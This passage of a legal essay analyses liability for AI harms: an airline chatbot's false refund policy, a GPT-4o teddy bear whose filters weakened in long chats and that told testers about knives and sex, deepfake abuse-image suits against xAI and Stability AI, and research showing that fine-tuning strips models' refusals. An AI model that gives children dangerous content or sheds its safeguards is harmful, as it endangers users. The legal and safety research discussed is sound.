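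Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. The link did not help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to think that one part of its website was more reliable than another. Air Canada provided no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot, so Rivers more or less inferred carelessness from the wrong answer, as Ramakrishnan would let a jury do after a plain malfunction. That seems fair when a company has all the evidence and offers none of it. A company that could prove thorough testing and a very low error rate would have a better defence, but *Moffatt* gives little indication of whether it would succeed.

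The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Rivers also seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10. No court has to follow the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today also notes that it did not come from a court, but describes it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

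The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that picks from answers people wrote in advance. If so, someone working for the airline probably wrote the false sentence, and the case is easy. When a language model invents a refund policy, it is harder to identify who was careless, because no person wrote the policy. But customers can't tell the two kinds of chatbot apart and rely on both in the same way.

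The decision doesn't mention a software supplier, and Moffatt never had to find one. If Air Canada thought a supplier was at fault, it could pursue that company under their contract. This arrangement makes sense for statements about a business's own prices and rules. Only the airline knew its refund policy, and a developer with thousands of customers could not check every answer against every customer's policies.

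### The Kumma tests

Much of what can go wrong with a talking toy comes from the model. Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One could not stay connected to the internet. The testers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations lasting up to an hour.

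Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model on a web page. By default, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the testers hadn't mentioned. Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running a model from the French company Mistral, so OpenAI was not responsible for that answer.

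The testers were adults, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask some of their questions in the same way. Their results are therefore evidence that the toys could be dangerous, but not that any child was hurt. Two of the toys, Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name) and a small robot called Miko 3, did much better and deflected most of the questions. Curio's small print lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so its toy may have used OpenAI's technology too. If it did, FoloToy would struggle to argue that nobody could build a safer toy with that technology.

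OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Reed and colleagues observe that companies in the AI supply chain often don't tell the businesses they supply about the risks they know of, probably for commercial reasons. FoloToy can't say that OpenAI withheld this risk, because the warning was public. A careful toy maker would have tested very long conversations or limited their length. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, which probably made it duller to talk to but left less room for a conversation to escalate.

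American law has long rejected the excuse that a dangerous part came from someone else. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a driver was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but New York's highest court held that Buick, as the maker of the finished car, still had to inspect its parts. The court also held that Buick owed this duty to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Nobody can inspect every conversation a model might have, but PIRG found Kumma's faults simply by talking to it.

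OpenAI may also have had a duty. If GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations, that could affect many products built on the model, and only OpenAI could fix the model itself. FoloToy was responsible for selling the model inside a teddy bear without adequate limits.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. A spokesperson said FoloToy had broken OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its toys and began a safety audit.

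Kumma was soon back on sale, according to *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP report carried by eNCA. FoloToy said on 25 November that it was gradually restoring sales after a week of review and testing. It is unclear which model the bear then used. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that FoloToy's website named Coze, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance, but Gizmodo found the website still advertising GPT-4o. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy replied when Futurism asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

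In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But a year later the group found similar faults in a panda and a rabbit from other companies, two of the seven toys it tested. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, and the panda listed ten places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

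OpenAI's suspension stopped the bear from using OpenAI's model, but OpenAI could not take the bear off the market. Kumma already worked with a Mistral model, so FoloToy could have kept selling it with that model. Only FoloToy could withdraw the whole product, which is a good reason for the deployer to have the main duty to make sure a toy is safe for children. OpenAI had less control, and how much it should have done depends largely on what it knew.

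### Before the developer has notice

OpenAI may have had no specific reason to suspect FoloToy before PIRG published its report, but it knew that some customers were making products for children. It had announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel earlier that year. OpenAI told PIRG that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use its models, and pointed to policies requiring businesses that build on them to "keep minors safe".

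PIRG later signed up for developer access to see what the companies would ask. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, while Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. The group then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

Asking whether a product is for children takes little effort, and Anthropic's form is evidence that a developer can do it. A careless but honest toy maker would answer truthfully, and the developer could then require filters or proof of testing. The question wouldn't stop a toy maker willing to lie, and it achieves little if the developer doesn't act on the answer. PIRG also managed to build its teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and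 teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News story. Anthropic also did not show its extra rules for products used by minors when a customer signed up as an individual.

A developer can also look for signs of child users after sign-up. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on API traffic to help protect minors. The system prompt for a talking bear will probably describe the toy, and software could flag that for review. Searching shops for toys that advertise a particular model is less reliable. PIRG found more than 20 advertised as using OpenAI's systems, but some of the listings misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said the toy also used Google's.

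A developer that had to investigate every customer might turn away small companies or refuse all children's products, including good educational ones. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) similarly argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that rules requiring developers to prevent dangerous modifications could lead them to restrict too much. A developer's duty before it has notice of a problem might therefore reasonably be to ask every customer a few questions and to check products aimed at children or people in crisis more closely.

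### Negligent entrustment

Continuing to supply a model is much harder to defend once the developer learns that a particular customer's product is dangerous. An injured person could then try a claim of negligent entrustment, as Jane Doe did over her alleged stalker's ChatGPT account. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant supplied something to another person, that it knew or had reason to know the recipient would probably use it dangerously, and that this use caused the injury. The defendant is liable for its own careless decision to supply, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it controlled what the recipient did later.

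Negligent entrustment claims can also cover sales. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and within hours she killed her father. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim to proceed. The shop would have had a far better defence if the mother had not called.

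The second *Restatement of Torts*, from 1965, contains two versions of the rule. Section 390 covers anyone who supplies a thing while knowing, or having "reason to know", that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. "Reason to know" depends on facts the supplier already has and does not require the supplier to investigate. Section 308 covers anyone who lets another person use a thing that remains under their own control, if they know or *should* know of the danger. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so section 308 seems the better fit, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that the developer should have asked questions before anyone complained.

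A claim under either section faces obstacles. Courts developed the claim for physical objects and may not accept that API access is a "thing". They also generally require physical injury, so a child might have a claim if she burned herself following a toy's instructions, but not if its sexual conversation upset her. The danger also has to come from the recipient. FoloToy looked careless after November 2025, but one bad product doesn't prove that a company will misuse every model it receives.

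On the known facts, OpenAI would have a good defence to such a claim, because it suspended FoloToy within a day of the report. If it had kept supplying GPT-4o unchanged for another month, a child injured during that month would have had a much stronger case. If OpenAI did restore access, it made a new decision to supply a customer with a known history, and it should have based that decision on evidence that the toy had changed. FoloToy's own assurance would be weak evidence, and an independent test like PIRG's in December would be better.

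### Fine-tuning and lost safeguards

Kumma's owners could switch models from a web page, so FoloToy was probably giving each model instructions rather than fine-tuning it. A business that fine-tunes a model can change its behaviour more deeply, and may damage its safeguards without meaning to.

The business chooses the training data, such as several thousand past customer conversations. With a hosted model, the business uploads the data and the developer runs the training on its own servers, so either company can test the new version before anyone uses it. With open weights, the business runs the training itself or hires someone to do it, and the developer may never learn that the new version exists.

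Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can make it more likely to give harmful answers. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2, and a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public collections of everyday requests and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After training on one popular collection, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from almost none to about one in six for Llama 2, and from about one in twenty to almost one in three for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

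Checking the training data beforehand may not reveal the problem. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues used software to pick 100 harmless-looking examples that they predicted would be especially damaging. A version of Llama 2 trained on them complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time. Few businesses would assemble such a dataset on purpose, but the result suggests that narrow training can affect behaviour that nobody thought to test.

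These models are old, and the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. Hosted services can also screen training data and filter the finished model's answers, which reduces the danger to users even if the model has become less safe. People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites Qi and colleagues' finding that this cost less than 20 US cents through OpenAI's own service, and argues that restricting open weights would therefore solve only part of the problem.

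This research makes the general danger easy for a developer to foresee. As Williams and colleagues point out, a developer can't predict what a particular customer's data will do, but it can expect that some harmless-looking jobs will weaken the model's safeguards. For ordinary fine-tuning, that casts some doubt on Choi's suggestion that retraining by third parties helps a developer argue that harm was unforeseeable. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service could run the same harmful requests before and after each job and warn the customer if the results got worse. It already has the model, the servers and the test questions, so the extra cost should be small.

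What the customer should foresee depends more on who the customer is. A software company that fine-tunes models for a living ought to know of research published in 2023. A furniture shop that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails probably doesn't, and it may not notice that the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests, because its testers will ask only about things like sofas and delivery dates. If the developer clearly warns the shop, both can foresee the danger, and the shop should carry more of the fault if it ignores the warning.

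When a business fine-tunes open weights, only that business can test the result, so it should have the main duty to do so. It may know too little about the original model to test the result well, which is a reason for the developer to publish its safety tests along with the weights. Williams and colleagues doubt that tort law and voluntary guidance would be enough. They expect that regulation will have to require developers to reduce the risks of modification, and place targeted duties on modifiers who could still make the model unacceptably dangerous. The EU already treats some modifiers as providers, depending on how much they change the model.

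### What contracts settle

A usage policy is the rules a developer makes its customers accept. OpenAI's policy prohibits any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, so OpenAI had a contractual right to suspend FoloToy without going to court. A policy also sets out the precautions the developer expects customers to take, so if a customer breaks it, that may help the developer argue that the customer was more at fault.

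Contracts for business software often contain an indemnity too, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Typically the customer covers claims about its own app, and the developer may cover claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright. Indemnities let the two companies agree in advance who will pay for a lawsuit and who will insure against it.

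Suppose a child is burned after following a toy's advice, and a jury awards $2 million, putting 70% of the fault on the toy maker and 30% on the developer. In some states the family could collect the full $2 million from either company. If the developer paid it all, it could normally recover the toy maker's $1.4 million share, or demand the entire $2 million if the toy maker had agreed to indemnify it in full. But if the toy maker had no money left, the developer might recover almost nothing, even with an indemnity. Neither the indemnity nor the toy maker's lack of money would change the family's claim against the developer.

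That is because a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The child never accepted OpenAI's terms, and two companies can't waive a third person's right to sue them. In *MacPherson*, the court also held that the lack of a contract with a manufacturer didn't stop an injured driver from suing it.

If the parents accepted the toy maker's terms when setting up the bear, those terms might require arbitration or limit what the parents can claim for themselves. But courts are often reluctant to enforce such limits when a defective product injures someone, and children can usually cancel contracts they make. Moffatt also had a contract with Air Canada, and its terms might have helped the airline if it had produced them.

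An outsider usually can't enforce a usage policy, but may be able to use it as evidence. A rule about keeping minors safe suggests that the developer expected children to use its customers' products. Using the rule this way could lead developers to drop such rules, so courts should give them credit for enforcing the rules, and much less for rules they never check. A developer could also require makers of children's products to carry liability insurance, which would help cover the indemnity they owe the developer and leave money for an injured child if the toy maker failed.

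## One lawsuit, a hosted model and an open one: the abuse-image claims against xAI and Stability AI

PIRG could name the model behind Kumma because a web page let the bear's owner choose it, but people harmed by an app they have never used may not know which model it runs on. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing over sexual images that someone made of them with a phone app. They first blamed Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but in July 2026 they changed their account and now blame Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from Stability AI. The app, the images and the crime are the same in both accounts, but xAI could have monitored the app's requests and cut it off, while Stability AI could have done neither.

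### How the claims changed

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the three, known in court as Jane Doe 1, that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. He had made them with AI from ordinary photographs, including one from a school dance. He had also shared images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, filed in federal court in San Jose on 16 March, police told Jane Doe 2's mother that he had used xAI's technology through a phone app. He had not used the Grok chatbot or xAI's social network, X, according to WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk’s xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

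The plaintiffs alleged that the unnamed app's maker had bought access to Grok, so xAI's own servers must have generated the images. They alleged this "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but can't yet prove. To show that xAI sells such access, they cited its announcement of an API for Grok's image and video generator. But xAI made that announcement on 28 January 2026, about a month after the arrest. It may have sold access earlier, but the announcement is weak evidence of what this app was using in 2025.

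The plaintiffs amended their complaint on 14 July. It now states that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report. Two plaintiffs with claims about Grok joined at the same time.

| Whose images | March 2026 complaint | July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
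| Jane Does 1, 2 and 3, Tennessee | xAI, through an app said to run on Grok | Stability AI, through an app said to rely on its tools |
| Jane Doe 4, Wyoming | Not yet a plaintiff | xAI; her stepfather used Grok |
| Jane Doe 5, Wisconsin | Not yet a plaintiff | xAI; a classmate's adult relative used Grok |

The five plaintiffs want to represent two proposed nationwide classes, according to Lieff Cabraser. One is for people whose childhood photographs were put through Grok, and the other is for those whose photographs were put through apps built on Stability AI's models. The app's maker is not a defendant, although it chose the model and decided what the app would do with it. The March complaint says such companies are often abroad, which may explain why the maker was not sued.

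### What xAI chose, saw and reported

xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, advertised Grok's willingness to make sexual content. In October 2025 it announced a "spicy mode" for its video generator. The plaintiffs allege that it used none of the industry's standard safeguards, such as removing sexual material from the training data or filtering requests and finished images. Instructions that xAI published in November told Grok to assume good intent, and that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. But the complaint also acknowledges an instruction forbidding child abuse material, so the claim that xAI used no standard safeguards seems exaggerated.

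The plaintiffs' main design argument is that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from also making them of children, so the only safe design is one that refuses all sexual images. A jury could find xAI's design defective without accepting that argument. xAI could have let users make sexual images of fictional adults while refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. This is the kind of reasonable alternative design required under the risk-utility test. It would have protected these plaintiffs, and xAI would have lost a feature with very little legitimate use.

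By early 2026 xAI had good reason to expect this kind of abuse. The complaint cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI then restricted Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers. These events don't show what xAI knew in 2025, but Jane Doe 4's stepfather was still using Grok after them, in February 2026.

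He allegedly generated about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her, taken when she was about 11. All of them would have passed through xAI's servers. After an especially extreme request, xAI sent a single report about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. That report helps the plaintiffs, because xAI has to explain why it recognised one request as abuse but missed or ignored thousands of others.

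xAI's report allegedly contained only the original, innocent photograph. It left out the generated images and the IP address that could have led police to the stepfather, and xAI allegedly did not respond when investigators asked for more, which held them up for weeks. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found 90% of xAI's reports unusable by police because they lacked information about the user.

Federal law requires online companies to report suspected child exploitation, but NCMEC has said that many companies send too little information because the law doesn't require more. The plaintiffs' claim that xAI broke the reporting law is therefore stronger for the images it never reported than for the poor quality of the report it did send. The delay could have led only to images that the stepfather made or traded during those weeks, so it will matter when he made or traded each one.

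The plaintiffs also rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child pornography crimes sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. A claim under this law avoids the limits on negligence claims for emotional distress alone. The plaintiffs say the class against xAI has thousands of members, and 2,000 awards of $150,000 would total $300 million.

But Masha's Law requires a crime committed knowingly, such as producing, possessing or distributing the images. xAI's servers allegedly produced, stored and distributed them, though it is uncertain whether a company "knows" what its servers produce automatically. The claim is much weaker against Stability AI, which never had the images if the app maker ran its own copy of the weights. Whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over images its own model generated is a separate question.

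xAI did not respond to requests for comment from NPR or from the author of CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Its position is easier to see in another case.

### The other Grok suits

Four people are suing xAI before Judge P. Casey Pitts in the same San Jose courthouse. Three say that Grok sexualised photographs they had posted on X in early January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports the allegation that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data.

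xAI asked to move the case to Texas, where X's terms tell users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three X users had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. That argument is weaker against the fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to have used X. It would also be weak against the Jane Does in the class action to the extent that other people uploaded their photographs.

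xAI has mostly lost these early disputes in California. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports. On 28 September he refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A similar case in New York is going to Texas, however, and a judge there refused to delay the move, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In October the Daily Journal reported that four law firms would lead the Grok deepfake litigation, according to Berger Montague, which represents the four plaintiffs. All these decisions are about procedure, and none of them tests whether xAI is liable.

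Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images to train it. If the plaintiff proves this, xAI will find it much harder to blame the abuse only on its users.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. The training data for the first version came from LAION-5B, a huge, lightly filtered collection of images from the web. The release included a filter to block sexual images, but anyone running the model could turn it off.

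The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI knew this version had been trained on child abuse images. Stanford researchers found such images in the dataset, but they published their study in 2023, after the release. The study is good evidence that the dataset contained the images, but weaker evidence that Stability AI knew about them in August 2022. The abuse images' effect on the model is also uncertain, because an image model can combine what it learns from adult pornography with what it learns from ordinary pictures of children. On the plaintiffs' own theory, training on adult material alone would have made the model dangerous.

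Second, they claim that Stability AI found a safer design and then gave it up. In November 2022 the company released version 2.0, after filtering adult content out of its training data. Users complained of censorship, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say Stability AI removed the restrictions from its next release to win them back.

NPR mentions a study of what people did with each version. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai, a website where people share images and modified models. They counted the results of three searches for explicit images linked to each version. They also compared the number of fine-tuned models tagged as sexual with the number of others. SDXL is the version that Stability AI released in July 2023.

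| Version | Results for explicit images | Sexual fine-tuned models | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The first column overstates the filter's effect, because few people used version 2 for anything. The ratios imply roughly 76,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 and about 930 based on version 2, a fall of nearly 99%. The last column is a fairer measure. Sexual models became less than half as common relative to other models, then more common than before once SDXL arrived. That supports the plaintiffs' account, but much less strongly than the first column seems to. The figures also cover sexual content in general, most of which may be lawful, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' architecture or in users' tastes may explain part of the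 pattern.

The study doesn't prove that Stability AI removed the safeguards from SDXL, because the company did not disclose how it had filtered that version's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer a return to sexual training data largely from how people used the model. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a laboratory comparison, found SDXL significantly safer than versions 1.5 and 2.1 when given the same kinds of prompts, which makes it harder to say that Stability AI simply took the safeguards out. This is compatible with the study's finding, because the laboratory tested the models as released, while people have modified most of the models on Civitai. What people can easily turn an open-weight model into is probably a better guide to the harm its developer could foresee than how the model behaves as released.

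An earlier loosening is better documented. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes version 2.1 as version 2.0 trained further with a much more lenient filter. Kamachee and colleagues counted the two versions together and found that they stayed unpopular, so looser filtering was not enough to bring users back. The company's internal messages from that period would show more about its reasons than any count of downloads or images.

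Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest safety was not a top priority, and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". Getty Images is also suing the company in California, but that case is about copying photographs and using Getty's trademark, not about abuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### From published weights to a crime

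Several people may have acted between Stability AI's release and the Tennessee images. Someone may have fine-tuned the model to make sexual images and uploaded the result to a public site. The app maker then put a version of it into an app, and the perpetrator supplied the girls' photographs. Kamachee and colleagues describe models being modified and re-uploaded several times.

Stability AI has no power over any of these steps once the weights are public. The sites that store the models have limited power. Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people in May 2025. Users then organised to archive more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face, which left some online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

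Stability AI could argue that the crime was a superseding cause. The perpetrator acted deliberately, and Stability AI had no contact with him. If the app maker built a product for undressing people, it too made a wrongful choice. Later modifications may also have greatly changed the model. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested several versions with harmful prompts and classed 55% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 as safe, but only 18% of those from Epic Realism, a community-made model. This supports Choi's view that heavy retraining by others can help a developer's defence.

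The argument against a superseding cause is that the safeguards were meant to prevent exactly this kind of crime. The Verge reported in 2022 that Stability AI had filtered version 2's training data to limit the model's ability to make child abuse images. After that, the company could hardly say it had no reason to expect such images. The limits on using later safety improvements as evidence shouldn't matter, because version 2 was released about three years before these images were made.

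It is less clear that Stability AI could have foreseen the harm from version 1, but it had an example to follow. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, another image generator, after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully at scale to make sexual images of particular people. OpenAI also kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so the example shows that filtering was possible, but not how much it would have reduced misuse of an open model.

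Tennessee law could well matter, because the suit includes subclasses for people in Tennessee. In *McClenahan v. Cooley* (1991), a driver left his keys in the ignition of a parked car. A thief took it and crashed while fleeing the police, killing people in another car. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that a jury could find the driver liable despite the theft. Releasing open weights resembles leaving the keys in a car, except that the developer can't take the weights back. But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because leaving keys in a car benefits nobody, while artists and researchers use open image models every day.

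Tennessee usually makes a negligent defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, which would help Stability AI if a jury could assign most of the fault to the perpetrator. But in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), the state's Supreme Court refused to compare a negligent defendant's fault with someone else's intentional wrong when that wrong was the foreseeable risk the defendant had created. If that rule applied, a jury that found Stability AI negligent might not be able to reduce its share because of the perpetrator's crime. The jury could still assign some fault to the app maker if it had been negligent rather than acted intentionally.

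It may be fairest to judge the chain by what the model could do when it was released. If version 1 could already make realistic sexual images once someone turned off its filter, the app maker was using an ability that Stability AI had published. Most of the responsibility should move to modifiers if they had to train version 2 on sexual images they supplied to give it that ability. Even version 1 is not a simple case, because Kamachee and colleagues report that people first misused it mainly to depict celebrities, and that tools released by others soon made it easy to target anyone with a few photographs online.

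Stability AI could also dispute factual cause. Version 1 remained available after version 2 came out, so filtering SDXL might only have sent the app maker back to the older model. By 2025 the app maker could also have used other companies' open models. Kamachee and colleagues reply that imperfect barriers still reduce abuse overall. That is a good reason to require them, but it doesn't prove that they would have stopped this particular person.

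### Proving which model made an image

These arguments about Stable Diffusion don't help the plaintiffs if the app ran on another model. Stability AI will no doubt point out that the same three people blamed a different company four months earlier. Their new account may be right, but as of July it was only an allegation.

Statistics about popular models can't establish which model the Tennessee app used. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied AI-generated sexual images on the message board 4chan and attributed 42.4% of them to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, and another 15.3% to Flux, an open-weight model from a different company. Even if the app were a random draw from that forum, Stable Diffusion would be the most likely single source, but a 42.4% chance is below the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely than not.

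A higher percentage might not be enough either. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said a bus had forced her into a parked car at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. Massachusetts' highest court would not let her hold the company liable without better evidence that it owned the bus.

The best evidence would be records that link the app to a model. If xAI keeps suitable logs, it could search them for the plaintiffs' photographs, which might confirm that Grok made the images or help rule it out. Stability AI has no such logs for copies that other people run, so the plaintiffs would need the app maker's software, server records or bills from a cloud company. The app maker may be abroad and unwilling to help. The images may contain a watermark or other hidden data, but editing or re-uploading can destroy it.

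Even the app's name may not be enough to identify the model that made the images. The March complaint lists ComfyUI among the platforms "built off Grok", but ComfyUI is also a popular way to run open models, including Stable Diffusion. An app can use several models at once or switch between them without telling users. The choice of model also affects how the images are dated. In the March complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that Jane Doe 3's images were no older than July 2025, because that was when xAI released Grok Imagine. If Stable Diffusion made the images, they could be older.

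The plaintiffs will probably also have to identify which version the app used. The allegation about child abuse images in the training data concerns early versions, and the allegation about weakened safeguards concerns a later one. If the app used version 1.5, the history of SDXL is mostly irrelevant to what happened in Tennessee. Another company, Runway, published version 1.5, so Stability AI might also dispute responsibility for its release.

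Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when victims could not identify who had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would be attractive here if the model must have come from either xAI or Stability AI, but it could have come from someone else.

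In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court ruled that a woman harmed by a drug her mother took while pregnant could sue several of its manufacturers and collect from each according to its market share. This approach suited the case because the companies had all used the same formula. Image models differ a lot in their training data and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless developer's model.

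## Releasing open weights: what OpenAI's gpt-oss release suggests about reasonable care

Stability AI cannot change or withdraw the copies of Stable Diffusion that other people hold, so a negligence claim against it must focus mainly on what it did before publishing the weights. The same goes for any developer of an open model. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 shows how much a developer can do before publication, because the company published its tests, its reasons and a summary of the criticism it received.

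OpenAI released two text-only models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests or to cause harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

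### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the model as released, which an attacker can change. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they trained versions of it to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

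OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For comparison, it used o3, a hosted model that it had rated below High, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

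| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, but clearly ahead on only one test |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | Roughly 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Equal or worse | Not compared |

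The one-point lead over o3 means little, because the margins of error on some tests were several points wide. In the model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on that test too. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions fell short of High. On the second question, OpenAI decided that the release would not significantly advance the frontier, because at least one existing open model came close on most of the biology tests.

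OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers, SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, to examine its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask about the other 11, and a jury would have to look at the reasons for each refusal, not just the number of refusals. For example, one of the three highly urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop a biology test from its safety thresholds. OpenAI kept the test because removing it would have left a gap.

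This is good evidence of care, but it doesn't prove the model was safe. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was fairly small and their software tools were simple. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

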